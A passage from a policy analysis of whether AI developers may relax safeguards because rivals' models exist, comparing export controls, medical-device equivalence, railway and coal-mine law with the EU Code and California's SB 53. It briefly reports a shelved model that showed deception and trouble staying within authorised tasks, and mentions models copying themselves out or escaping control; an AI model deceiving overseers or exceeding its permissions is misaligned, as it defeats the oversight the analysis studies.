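Qi treats Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its safety policy as confirmation that careful firms give way under competition. The paper also cites evidence about speed. In November 2025, xAI, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released frontier models in less than two weeks. The next month, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared an internal "Code Red" after Google's Gemini 3 beat ChatGPT on major benchmarks, and moved resources to speed up OpenAI's response. Companies hurry when a rival gets ahead, but neither episode shows that any of them weakened a safeguard.

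The spread of competitor clauses is more direct evidence. Anthropic published a broad clause in October 2024, and within about six months the other five developers had published theirs. They may have copied Anthropic or arrived at the same convenient idea independently. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon were publishing their first frameworks, so they had no earlier, stricter rule to loosen.

There is also substantial evidence of restraint. Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected defenders early access to their strongest cyber models. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). The Wall Street Journal described more deception and trouble staying within authorised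 tasks. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The shelving shows that a leading developer will sometimes hold back a finished model while its rivals keep releasing theirs. It is a weaker test of the parity argument, because the problem was the model's own deceptive behaviour, which a rival's equally capable product would not have changed. OpenAI also still had GPT-6 Astra, which shared first place on Epoch AI's general index in October, so it could wait without falling far behind. A harder test would be a model whose only danger was its usefulness to attackers, with a rival already selling something similar.

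*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026), which draws on more than two dozen sources, describes debates at Anthropic and OpenAI about whether to stop releasing future frontier models publicly and use them only internally. Some insiders thought companies should stop training new models altogether. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it had delayed the initial training of a recent model to improve security.

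Keeping a model internal prevents the public from misusing it, but its developer can still use it to build the next one. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." By Fudenberg and Koh's reasoning, keeping models internal could even intensify the development race, because competitors would see less of what each company had.

### The "race to the top"

Amodei's "race to the top" strategy relies on competition to raise standards instead of lowering them. This might work for commercial reasons. Williams and colleagues note that a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff, and that early adopters of a practice may gain influence over later regulation.

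Amodei gave his fullest defence of Anthropic's record in October 2026, in reply to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. According to *“I take responsibility”: Amodei defends Anthropic's race to the top* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei listed nine decisions that had cost the company money and made AI safer. One was to withhold Mythos-class models from the public until June, though Anthropic already had them in February. Amodei wrote that doing so had probably "sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He also cited the company's support for California's SB 53 safety law and its strict biological filters, which he said competitors used as a selling point against it.

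*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises Calvin's own list of Anthropic's actions. According to the list, Anthropic had arranged $500 billion of computing deals, was spending heavily on speeding up AI research, and had created a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules for internal use. The company had also commented that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes gave the company necessary flexibility. He conceded that it could have handled some other episodes better.

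Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic made substantial sacrifices through the decisions on Amodei's list, but thinks other legitimate considerations forced several of those decisions.

Other critics object to the strategy itself. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and points out that Anthropic is winning the race. Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, does not claim to know whether it is right to build a dangerous technology because one would do it more safely than others, but he argues that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to change the conditions that seem to require it.

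US antitrust law would be an obstacle for companies that wanted to change those conditions together. Felstead (2025) warns in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that fear of legal action may deter them from cooperating even when it would be beneficial.

CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, is harsher than Karpf, describing Anthropic's real strategy as racing as fast as possible to the most capable AI it thinks it can control. But CA23 grants that Anthropic has "probably counterfactually improved" some competitors' safety practices, compared with what those competitors would have done otherwise. Amodei claims such an effect too, but the nine decisions he lists are good evidence only that Anthropic gave something up, not that anyone else became more careful as a result.

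Safety frameworks are probably the best example of a practice that spread. Thirteen organisations had one by October 2025, two years after Anthropic introduced its first. But government pressure and customer demand could also explain many of them, and a framework is much easier to copy than a four-month delay.

The same gap in the evidence affects claims that competition erodes safeguards. A company that loosens a filter a month after a rival's release may be responding to the rival, or may have been planning for months to stop blocking harmless requests. A company that postpones a model may be acting on principle, or may lack the computing power to serve it. To tell which, outsiders would need to know what safeguards and release date the company had planned before its rival moved, and companies rarely publish such plans. Companies also have more reason to announce a costly delay than a weakened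 filter, so the public record probably overstates restraint relative to erosion.

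## How have regulators and courts outside AI treated "it is already available"?

People in other industries argued before AI developers did that a product adds little danger because something like it already exists. Exporters ask the US government to lift a control because a foreign company sells the same machine. Medical device makers get new products onto the market by showing that they resemble existing ones. European railway engineers compare a new system with those in service, and mining companies tell judges that if they do not dig the coal, somebody else will.

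The exporter and the mining company argue that refusing them would be futile, while the device maker and the railway engineer argue that the new product is no worse than one society already accepts. An AI developer that claims parity often makes both arguments at once. In the other industries, though, someone other than the seller usually decides whether such claims are true.

### Export controls and foreign availability

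The United States and its allies have restricted exports of commercial products with military uses since 1949. Early laws allowed these controls even if buyers could get the product elsewhere, according to *Export Controls* (1988), a report by Congress's auditor, the GAO. In 1977 Congress told the president to stop controlling products that were available elsewhere unless national security required it.

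In June 2026, the Commerce Department's export rules still included a procedure for testing these claims. Part 768, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, requires a claim to pass four tests.

| Test | What it means | Evidence the bureau has found useful |
|---|---|---|
| Available in fact | The country makes the item or can get it from a third country | Sales receipts, shipping papers, an eyewitness report of the item in use |
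| Non-US source | The supplier is outside US jurisdiction | Names of manufacturers, a list of components and where they came from |
| Sufficient quantity | There is enough to make the control ineffective; for a country such as China, enough to meet its military needs | Serial production, spare factory capacity, an expert estimate of the country's needs |
| Comparable quality | The item is alike in function, technology, performance, upkeep, service life and anything else relevant to the control's purpose | A sample, a laboratory comparison, statements from users |

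One piece of evidence is usually not enough to meet a test, and the tests also exclude some products. An American exporter cannot rely on another American company's product, since the government could restrict that too. GPT-5.5, which Anthropic cited in its dispute over the June 2026 order, would have failed for this reason. When the destination is a friendly country, an item ordinarily does not count as available if buyers need a national security licence from a cooperating government to get it.

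If the Secretary of Commerce accepts a claim that an item is available abroad, the control normally ends, but the president can keep it by declaring that its absence would harm national security. This override lasts six months, and the president can extend it by up to twelve more. During that time the government must negotiate restrictions with the countries where the item is available. If the talks fail, the control lapses.

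Part 768 also tries to stop many small exceptions from adding up. A company refused a licence can ask for approval of that one shipment by arguing that the buyer can get the item elsewhere. The Secretary must refuse if the approval would itself make the control ineffective, and the procedure is not meant to let a country build up a sufficient quantity over several shipments.

The Bureau of Industry and Security used this procedure in 2014 for plasma etching machines, which carve circuit patterns into silicon wafers. US companies needed a licence to sell the more precise ones to China. On 16 July SEMI, a trade association for the chip-equipment industry, told the bureau that Chinese companies were already making comparable machines. The bureau opened the case on 8 September with its *Notice of Foreign Availability Assessment* (2014), giving the public 15 days to comment and requesting model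 names, production figures, Chinese exports and any test results. Officials then visited a company in China that made the machines and a chip factory there that used one.

In a decision published on 9 February (Federal Register, 2015), the Under Secretary for Industry and Security found that China had enough machines of comparable quality, so the control could no longer achieve its purpose. In May, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2014 Plenary Agreements Implementation and Country Policy Amendments* (2015) made the machines, and the software and technology for producing them, eligible for an exception that let civilian customers buy without a licence. Removing the control entirely was harder because the machines were also on a control list shared by 41 countries, and the United States had to propose the change to the others.

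That decision took five months from the opening of the case, but earlier ones had taken much longer. By July 1987, according to GAO, the Commerce Department had begun 35 assessments and completed nine. Those nine took an average of 16 months, compared with the 90 days Congress had envisioned. Two led to the removal of controls, on wafer saws and on a type of infrared detector. Three found that no licence had been needed, and four found that the item was not available abroad. One unfinished case had been open for 47 months.

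The delay came partly from the difficulty of getting evidence about foreign products and partly from the Defense Department. Commerce officials said the Defense Department often disputed findings that an item was available but had never opposed a finding that one was unavailable. GAO (1987) also told Congress that few companies had asked for determinations and that the 1985 amendments had not reduced the number of controlled products as intended.

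Governments have also set the argument aside when they considered a technology important enough. In 1996 President Clinton ordered that encryption products could stay under export controls even where comparable foreign products were or appeared to be available, partly because the evidence about those foreign products was classified. Part 768 still exempts encryption products from mandatory review. Encryption software is one of the closest precedents for AI models, because anyone with a copy can make more.

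In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China without waiting for its allies. Many companies objected that foreign suppliers would make the sales instead. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023) that the national security concerns were urgent enough to justify acting first and seeking agreement afterwards. The bureau dropped one control after a commenter explained that it covered tools available outside the United States and widely used for older chips. The bureau said it did so because the control reached beyond advanced chips, so it did not concede that foreign availability defeats a control.

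The law has moved the same way. An older provision of the U.S. Code directed the president not to control goods that were available abroad without restriction, in sufficient quantity and of comparable quality. The current Code states as policy that controls one country imposes alone on widely available items "generally are less effective".

### Medical devices and substantial equivalence

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requires the highest-risk medical devices to go through premarket approval, which normally includes clinical evidence. Most other devices that need a review take a quicker route called 510(k), in which the manufacturer has to show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on the market, known as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use, and any differences in technology must not raise new kinds of questions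 about safety or effectiveness. Laboratory tests often suffice, and the FDA rarely asks for a clinical trial.

*Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process*, a case study of a surgical robot, notes that comparing a new device with an older one can support the conclusion that the new device introduces no new hazards and works at least as well. But if the old device was dangerous, the new one may be too. Vague definitions of "intended use" have also let the FDA clear significantly altered devices as equivalent to established ones.

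The predicate may have come through 510(k) too, which creates chains of comparison. Zargar and Carr (2018), in *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, traced these chains for all 77 surgical meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. Surgeons implant these meshes to support damaged tissue. The typical mesh cited one predicate, usually only a few years old, but had 33 ancestors over about seven generations. Of the 400 older devices in the network, 97% descended from six meshes sold before 1976, when manufacturers did not yet have to show that a device was safe or effective. The FDA's public files contained no clinical evidence for any of the 11 ancestors with more than 100 descendants.

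Each step in such a chain can be small and reasonable, yet the changes add up. If, hypothetically, every generation kept 95% of its predecessor's relevant features, the seventh would keep only about 70% of the original's (0.95^7). Flaws can also pass from one device to the next. Zargar and Carr found that 12 of the 74 meshes with a traceable ancestry descended from one or more of three meshes that manufacturers had recalled because of serious flaws in design or materials. Those three were on the market for three to five years before their recall, long enough to become predicates for others.

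The best-known failure is an artificial hip in which a metal ball moved against a metal socket. Citeline's *Researchers Push FDA To Raise Standards For Metal-On-Metal Hips* identifies it as the ASR system made by DePuy, a Johnson & Johnson company. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced its claims of equivalence back through 95 devices. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after surgeons had implanted it in about 93,000 people worldwide.

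UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a summary by Redberg's university, reports that the rate of repair surgery for metal-on-metal hips was often at least four times the rate for traditional ones. The FDA classed them as high-risk, yet they had reached patients without clinical trials. A device could still serve as a predicate after its maker voluntarily recalled it, unless the FDA had ordered its removal or a court had found it misbranded. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Delays and Difficulties in Assessing Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* (2012) reports that the FDA ordered manufacturers in May 2011 to study the hips already in use. The FDA did not require full approval for the hips until 2016.

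Recall statistics are less one-sided. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports a study by Zuckerman and colleagues of the 113 most serious recalls from 2005 to 2009. Of the recalled devices, 80 (71%) had come through 510(k), and 13 of those 80 were in the high-risk class that is supposed to get the stricter review.

The figure of 71% is less damning given how many more devices go through 510(k) than through premarket approval. The same review's figures for 2003 to 2007 imply roughly 11,900 clearances of low- and moderate-risk devices through 510(k), against about 170 original premarket approvals, or 70 to one. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* (Dubin, Simon and colleagues, 2021) compared the two routes using data on 28,556 individual devices. Although 97% of the recalled devices had come through 510(k), a device with premarket approval was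 2.7 times as likely to be recalled at any given time as one cleared through 510(k), and 7.3 times as likely to have a high-risk recall.

Defenders of 510(k) can fairly cite these results, but the results do not show that comparing a device with an earlier one works as well as clinical trials. Devices that need full approval, such as pacemakers, are inherently more dangerous, so a fault in one is more likely to justify a recall. A better test would compare similar devices that reached the market by different routes.

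The defence is stronger for ordinary products. Dhawan, Boric and colleagues (2026), in *Risk of Recall Among Plastic Surgery Devices*, found that manufacturers had recalled 197 (6.2%) of 3,194 devices cleared between 2008 and 2023, and that only 11 (0.3%) had a recall in the most serious class. Requiring a new trial for every slightly better suture or clamp would be expensive and delay improvements. *Mapping the genealogy of medical device predicates in the United States* uses the similarity of texts in the FDA's database to suggest that the standard for equivalence has not loosened since 2003. However, similar wording is only indirect evidence that devices are similar, and changes can still accumulate even if the standard stays the same.

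The US Supreme Court has not treated a device's equivalence to one already on the market as a finding that it is safe. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), a patient whose pacemaker had failed sued the manufacturer under state law. The company argued that FDA clearance through the 510(k) process shielded it, but the court let the case go ahead, largely because that process assesses equivalence, not safety. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the court gave manufacturers of fully approved devices broad protection from such claims. A company that uses the quicker 510(k) route can therefore still be sued under state law over its device.

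### Railways: at least as good overall

Under the GAMAB principle ("globally at least as good"), European railways compare a new system's overall risk with that of an existing one, so engineers can accept more of one hazard in exchange for less of another. Suppose an existing metro line causes three deaths from collisions and one at the doors per billion passenger-kilometres. A driverless line with one death from collisions and two at the doors would pass, because the total falls from four to three.

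A 2013 European Union regulation sets out a related method for assessing the risks of significant changes to the railways. A company may use an existing system as its reference only if that system has proved acceptably safe in use, would still qualify for approval today, and has similar functions and operating conditions. Where the two systems differ, the company must show that the new one is at least as safe or add protective measures. An independent body checks the assessment.

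In the metal hip case, 510(k) did not require that the reference device still qualify for approval. That requirement keeps a company from justifying a new system by pointing to an old one that nobody would now allow.

The comparison also sets a minimum level of safety. An operator must match or beat the reference system, and cannot justify removing signals from its own line by pointing to another line that has none. If engineers make the comparison honestly for each new system, the risk per journey stays level or falls. By contrast, AI frameworks that allow each new model a small increase in risk over a moving baseline let risk rise gradually.

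Limiting the risk per journey does not limit total harm, because a second, equally safe line that attracts new passengers will add accidents. It is also hard to credit the principle with the railways' safety record. Deaths on EU railways have fallen considerably since 2010, but most victims are trespassers and people at level crossings, whom a comparison between train systems does little to protect. Inspections and separate national rules have also contributed to the decline.

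### Coal mines and the claim that others would fill the gap

Courts have examined futility claims most closely in disputes about coal. A company, or the agency that leases it land, argues that refusing a mine would not reduce greenhouse gas emissions because power stations and steelworks would buy the same amount of coal elsewhere. Economists call this assumption perfect substitution.

In *WildEarth Guardians v. Bureau of Land Management* (2017), a US federal appeals court considered leases covering about two billion tons of coal, which would extend two very large mines in Wyoming. The bureau had concluded that emissions would be about the same without the leases because other mines would make up the difference. The court found that this assumption lacked adequate evidence and contradicted basic economics. Taking that much coal off the market would raise its price, and power companies would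 burn less of it and more of other fuels.

Even if other mines replaced 99% of the two billion tons, refusing the leases would keep 20 million tons from being burned, and that amount may matter. The court told the bureau to redo its analysis but left the leases in place. So an agency could still approve a mine after estimating how much of its coal other mines would replace.

An Australian judge went further in *Gloucester Resources v Minister for Planning* (2019). The company wanted to dig an open-cut mine near Gloucester, New South Wales, for coal used in steelmaking. It argued that if the court refused, steelmakers would get their coal from other mines, with emissions at least as high. Brian Preston, the chief judge of the state's Land and Environment Court, found no evidence that refusal would cause another mine to open. He also rejected the argument in principle, reasoning that the possibility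 of another mine doing the same damage did not justify approving one that certainly would. He had other reasons to refuse, including the mine's effects on the landscape and the community, so his rejection of the company's argument may not have decided the case on its own.

Other courts have accepted the substitution argument. In 2016 Queensland's Court of Appeal upheld a decision on the Alpha mine, in which a lower court had found that power stations would burn as much coal whether or not the mine opened. The outcomes differed partly because of the evidence and partly because of state law. But the rulings against mines all require whoever claims that others would fill the gap to show how much of it they would fill, which most AI safety frameworks do not.

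### Negligence when several companies contribute

People who sue for negligence normally have to show that they would not have been harmed but for the defendant's conduct. This test works badly when several companies did the same thing. Williams and colleagues give the example of a worker at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Each company can truthfully say that the worker would have fallen ill even if it had protected him. In some jurisdictions, courts would hold all five liable anyway.

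In the leading English case, *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), more than one employer had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma. It was medically impossible to establish whose asbestos had started the disease, so under the ordinary test no employer would have had to pay. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, held each of these employers liable because each had materially increased the risk.

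*Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011) applied the rule to a small increase over a baseline. Enid Costello had worked in the offices of a factory that exposed her to low levels of asbestos, and she had also breathed in the small amount present in the general environment. The environmental exposure gave her a risk of mesothelioma of about 24 in a million, and her work added about 4.4. On those figures, the chance that her work caused the disease was

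4.4 / (24 + 4.4) = about 15%

The employer argued that it should not be liable unless it had at least doubled her risk. The Supreme Court disagreed and held that adding 18% to her existing risk was enough. A 2006 statute made a liable employer responsible for the full compensation.

English courts have largely confined the exception to mesothelioma, where the medical uncertainty is unusual, and it applies only to negligent defendants. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not become liable merely because a rival's model had contributed to the same harm.

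By the reasoning in the *T.J. Hooper* case (1932), competitors' carelessness is evidence of normal practice, but it does not settle what a company owes to the people it may harm. Two tugboats lost their barges in a storm that their captains would have avoided if they had heard the forecasts on working radios. Few tug companies supplied radios at the time. Judge Learned Hand still held the owner responsible, on the ground that a whole industry may be slow to adopt a useful precaution and that courts must decide what is required.

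Williams and colleagues think an AI company could be in a particularly weak legal position if it identified a risk, introduced safeguards and then loosened them because of a competitor, since it could hardly argue that it had not foreseen the harm. Liability might also arise when several models contribute to one person's injury, for example by producing sexual images of someone without consent. They consider this a real possibility but do not offer a full legal analysis.

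### What carries over to AI models

The export rules are the closest match to the parity argument, and many versions of the argument that developers use would fail under them. Under Part 768, quality includes every attribute relevant to the purpose of the control. If the purpose is to keep dangerous help away from attackers, a rival's monitoring and refusals count in the comparison, so an equally capable model with strong safeguards is not comparable to one with weaker safeguards. The developer would also have to supply evidence like SEMI's for etching machines, and an agency would judge it, not the developer.

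The medical and railway cases suggest asking whether the existing product is a suitable standard for comparison. European railway rules allow comparison only with a system that could be approved today, so a careless developer's model would be a poor reference under similar rules. Under the 510(k) process for medical devices, such a model might serve as the starting point for a long line of successors.

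Some of this reasoning applies poorly to AI models because they can be copied at almost no cost. The American coal ruling relied on scarcity, since removing one supplier raises the price and buyers use less. When a model's weights are public, one release can supply everyone who has the hardware, and withholding a second model does not make copies of the first more expensive. The argument that withholding is futile is therefore stronger for a capability already available in open weights than it was for coal. It is weaker for closed models, since companies sell access, compete on price and can cut off customers. The export test of sufficient quantity also changes. Judging whether China had enough etching machines took site visits, but for open weights the question is mostly who can run them.

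A mistaken parity claim is also harder to correct once a developer has relied on it to publish model weights. The Commerce Department can review a finding of foreign availability if conditions change and restore the control. DePuy could stop selling its hip implant, although that did not help patients who already had one. The developer can neither restore control over the weights nor stop others from distributing them.

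AI also changes faster than the industries in these cases. The etching case took five months, about as long as the best open-weight models lag behind leading closed ones on cyber tasks. A developer's claim of parity could therefore be false when it is filed and true by the time an agency decides. Slow procedures suit products such as trains, for which a comparison usually stays valid for years.

Finally, the older fields have records that AI lacks. Epidemiologists could estimate Costello's risk because doctors had followed mesothelioma for decades. Stephen Graves, who helped trace the metal hip's ancestry, ran Australia's national joint registry. It records hip replacements and the operations to repair them, so he could show that one design was failing more often than others. Nobody keeps a comparable register of the harm done with each AI model. Even medical devices containing AI often enter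 the market with little clinical evaluation, according to *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, and nearly all of them come through 510(k).

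## What do AI laws and codes now say about other developers' models?

The European Union and California treat rivals' models differently in their rules for frontier AI developers. Under the EU's code, a developer can rely on another company's model in a few defined situations, mainly to reduce its security work or its reporting. California's law leaves rival AI models out of its definition of the risks a developer must manage. Neither settles whether a developer may weaken its safeguards or widen access because an equally dangerous model is already available.

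### Which models the EU rules cover

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) sets out one way of meeting them. Signing is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show in some other way that they comply.

The Act defines systemic risk by comparing models with each other. The experts who chaired the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say, in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, that a systemic risk is one specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Matching a leading rival therefore brings a developer under the strictest rules, whereas under some safety frameworks it is a reason to relax requirements.

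A definition tied to the frontier changes as the frontier advances. Suppose three models can guide a novice through a certain attack today, and fifty can in two years, when the leading models can do far more. The skill would no longer be specific to the frontier, so a new model that has it might fall outside the rules even though the attack has become easier. The Act currently limits this effect with a fixed threshold, presuming systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. The chairs cited estimates that hundreds of models will pass that threshold within a few years. They had drafted the chapter for only 5 to 15 companies, and asked the Commission to confine the duties to risks specific to the frontier.

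### When a better open-weight model removes the security duties

Signatories have to protect their models against theft, leaks and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief could download the more capable model for free.

This exemption covers only inferior models, so parity is not enough. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template that developers can adapt, likewise keeps strong security for models that are "not inferior". GLM-5.3, for example, scored slightly below Mythos Preview at building exploits, so Anthropic could not have claimed the exemption for Mythos Preview on that measure. Google DeepMind's own provision is looser because it also covers models about level with public ones.

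The Code does not specify which capabilities have to be inferior. A closed model might be weaker than an open one overall but better at virology, and a biological weapons programme would still have a reason to steal it. That model would stay protected under a skill-by-skill comparison but not under a single overall index. The Code does specify that comparisons are between individual model versions, so a company cannot use its weaker public version to exempt a stronger internal one.

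The exemption also removes security duties that go beyond preventing theft, such as isolating a model so that it cannot copy itself out of the company's systems and checking training data for signs of tampering. A better open-weight model gives thieves less reason to steal a company's model, but it doesn't protect customers whose provider's model has been sabotaged.

### The lighter route for models that resemble a safe one

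The Code also lets a developer show that a new model is a "similarly safe or safer model" by comparing it with a "safe reference model", one systemic risk at a time. This is somewhat like the 510(k) process for medical devices. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together. Once the company has shown that Opus is safe, it can apply similar safeguards to the smaller Sonnet and rely on the comparison.

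To serve as the reference, a model must meet three conditions:

1. It was on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or it has been through the Code's full risk assessment, with an acceptable result, and the AI Office (the part of the Commission that enforces these rules) has received the report.
2. The developer making the comparison can see enough of the model's architecture, capabilities, tendencies and safeguards.
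3. There are no other reasonable grounds to think that its risks are unacceptable.

The new model must then score no higher than the reference model on tests of general ability and of the particular danger, except for minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. The developer must also foresee no materially different way for the harm to happen, and know of no difference in safeguards that would materially increase the risk. It must leave a safety margin for what it does not know about the reference model.

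A developer that meets these conditions has less to do:

- It need not bring in independent evaluators before release, or give outside evaluators free access afterwards.
- It need not publish a summary of its report on the model.
- If the model qualifies for every systemic risk identified, the developer can skip the update that the Code otherwise requires every six months for its most capable models.

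The developer still has to justify the comparison in a report to the AI Office before release. It also cannot use the comparison to drop safeguards, because a model with weaker protection than the reference model would usually fail the test. This is the main difference from the parity clauses in company frameworks, which can let a developer loosen its safeguards because a rival's are weak.

A rival's model could in principle be the reference, but few would qualify. The Code assumes that a developer knows enough about its own models, and about any other model for which it has all the information a full assessment would need, including the weights. That rules out nearly every closed rival model unless the two companies exchange confidential information. An open-weight model comes closer, but its weights do not reveal everything about how its developer trained it. If it came out after July 2025,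 it also cannot qualify unless its developer has completed the assessment and reported to the AI Office.

The rules are more lenient for older models. A model that reached the market before July 2025 can qualify as a reference without ever having had the assessment, much as later surgical meshes were cleared through a chain of comparisons going back to devices sold before 1976. The consequences should be smaller here, because a new model can't score materially higher than its reference, and a mid-2025 model now sets a low limit. For a small or cheap new model, this route is a sensible way to save effort.

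The Code also handles a discredited reference better than the 510(k) process did. If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete all the work it skipped. That is still a long time for an AI model, since the best open-weight models trail the leaders by roughly six months.

The Code is less clear about chains of comparison. Suppose each new model scores 2% higher than the last, and each developer treats the increase as minor. If every model could serve as the reference for the next, the tenth would score 22% higher than the original (1.02^10 ≈ 1.22). If all ten had to be compared with the original, the developers of the later models would have to show that a much larger increase was harmless. The Code seems to prevent such chains by requiring that a newer reference model has completed the full assessment, which a model assessed by the lighter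 route has not, but the text does not make this explicit.

### Can a rival's model excuse weaker safeguards in the EU?

Williams and colleagues concluded in October 2025 that the Code appears to permit comparison with open models for security, but that its position on safety measures such as filters and monitoring is "less clear".

Several of the Code's provisions count against the parity argument. Signatories may develop, release or use a model only if they determine that the systemic risks "stemming from the model" are acceptable, which seems to refer to the model's own risk rather than its difference from a rival's. The Code exempts some models from its security duties because open-weight alternatives exist, but it has no such exemption for safety measures, which must withstand attempts to break them. It also endorses precaution where evidence is poor and asks readers to interpret every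 duty in light of the aim of reducing systemic risk.

Each company writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. The Code requires measurable tiers based on the model's capabilities for the main dangers, and a justification of why using them keeps risk acceptable. It doesn't specify whether "acceptable" is absolute or relative. Its description of biological and cyber attack risks refers to "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" without giving a baseline. A developer could argue that an open-weight model has already lowered the barriers and that its own model hardly lowers them further. It could support this with a market analysis of other models' capabilities, which the Code lists as a legitimate source of information.

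The first reading is more natural, because an exemption for security alone would be odd if companies could already cite rivals' models to justify weaker protection of every kind. But the second is plausible, and a company under commercial pressure would have a reason to argue for it. The AI Office could settle the question by issuing guidance, since the Code has to be read together with the Office's guidance.

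A developer that succeeded with the parity argument would still have some continuing duties. Its report must list the foreseeable conditions under which its justification would fail, and it must update the report if one of them occurs. If it relied on a rival's poorly protected model, one obvious condition would be the rival strengthening its filters or withdrawing the model. The developer must also revise the report when the use of its own model changes materially. If a deliberate change to the model is the cause, it must finish the new assessment before offering the changed model. Most company frameworks make no such provision for a parity claim that becomes false after release. These duties help much less once a developer has published a model's weights.

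### California's baseline

California's legislature passed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), from a database of AI laws, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a frontier model that does at least one of three things:

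- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight;
- escapes the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes risk from information that a model provides if people can already get it in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is one trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, which includes competitors such as GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.3. A model that repeats a journal article's description of a step in growing a virus therefore adds no catastrophic risk under the definition, but the risk counts if the only other way to learn that step is to ask a competitor's model. The footnote in Anthropic's 2023 policy similarly kept other companies' language models out of the policy's baseline.

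The baseline isn't fixed at a date, however, so next year's textbooks will count. Specialised AI tools trained on narrow data may count too, since they are not foundation models. Text written by a general-purpose model and posted on a public website is a harder case, because the website is not a foundation model but the information came from one. If such pages count, answers from rivals' models could enter the baseline after all, once somebody publishes them.

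The exclusion also covers only information, so it does not apply when a model attacks a network by itself or escapes its developer's control, even if textbooks describe hacking. It also would not clearly cover a model that spends weeks helping a novice work through failed experiments, because a published protocol does not offer that help in a substantially similar form.

Rivals' models could still matter in other parts of the law. Harm from a model combined with other software does not count if the model "did not materially contribute" to it. If an attacker combined two companies' models, as in the experiments by Jones and colleagues, the company whose model did the difficult part could hardly deny that its model contributed materially. But the law has no test for dividing the contribution between the two companies.

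SB 53 does not limit how much risk a developer may take. Companies with frontier models and more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and follow it, but they choose the thresholds and safeguards themselves. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which dangers the framework must address, but doesn't restrict the reasons a company can give for going ahead. A company could therefore recognise that its model poses a catastrophic risk, cite a clause in its published framework that allows for careless competitors, and loosen its safeguards without obviously breaking the law. If it changed the framework to add such a clause, it would have 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

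The law gives outsiders limited means of challenging a parity claim. It forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Because a developer can see little of a closed rival, it could often defend an honest mistake about that rival's safeguards. According to a California Legislature analysis, the amendments that added the exemption for public information also removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030.

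SB 53 is also poorly suited to decisions about widening access. A developer must publish a report before or when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. Giving the model to selected partners counts as deployment, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Opening the same model to everyone later does not seem to require another report, although many more people could then misuse it.

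From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. This review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so any change to the baseline in that definition would probably have to start outside the review.

### New York and the federal government

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The version legislators had passed that June would have barred a developer from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". A company could have argued that its release was reasonable because a rival's model had already made the harm possible. That argument would be much weaker under California's definition, provided New York also adopted the phrase "other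 than a foundation model". Without those words, an exclusion for publicly accessible information might also cover the answers of a freely available rival model.

Neither the 2024 NTIA report nor the June 2026 federal export order on Anthropic's models gave developers a test to pass or a right to justify wider access by citing a rival's product. The older export procedure for assessing foreign availability shows what a federal test might look like, but it was written for exporters of controlled goods.

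SB 53 lets California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with an equally strict federal standard in place of the state's, but only for reporting critical safety incidents. Accepting such a standard would not change California's definition of catastrophic risk or its baseline.

### The rules side by side

| Rule | Baseline | Do rivals' models count? | Who has to show it | What the text leaves open |
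|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, security duties | Any open-weight model | Yes, if one is more capable than the developer's model | The developer | Which capabilities to compare |
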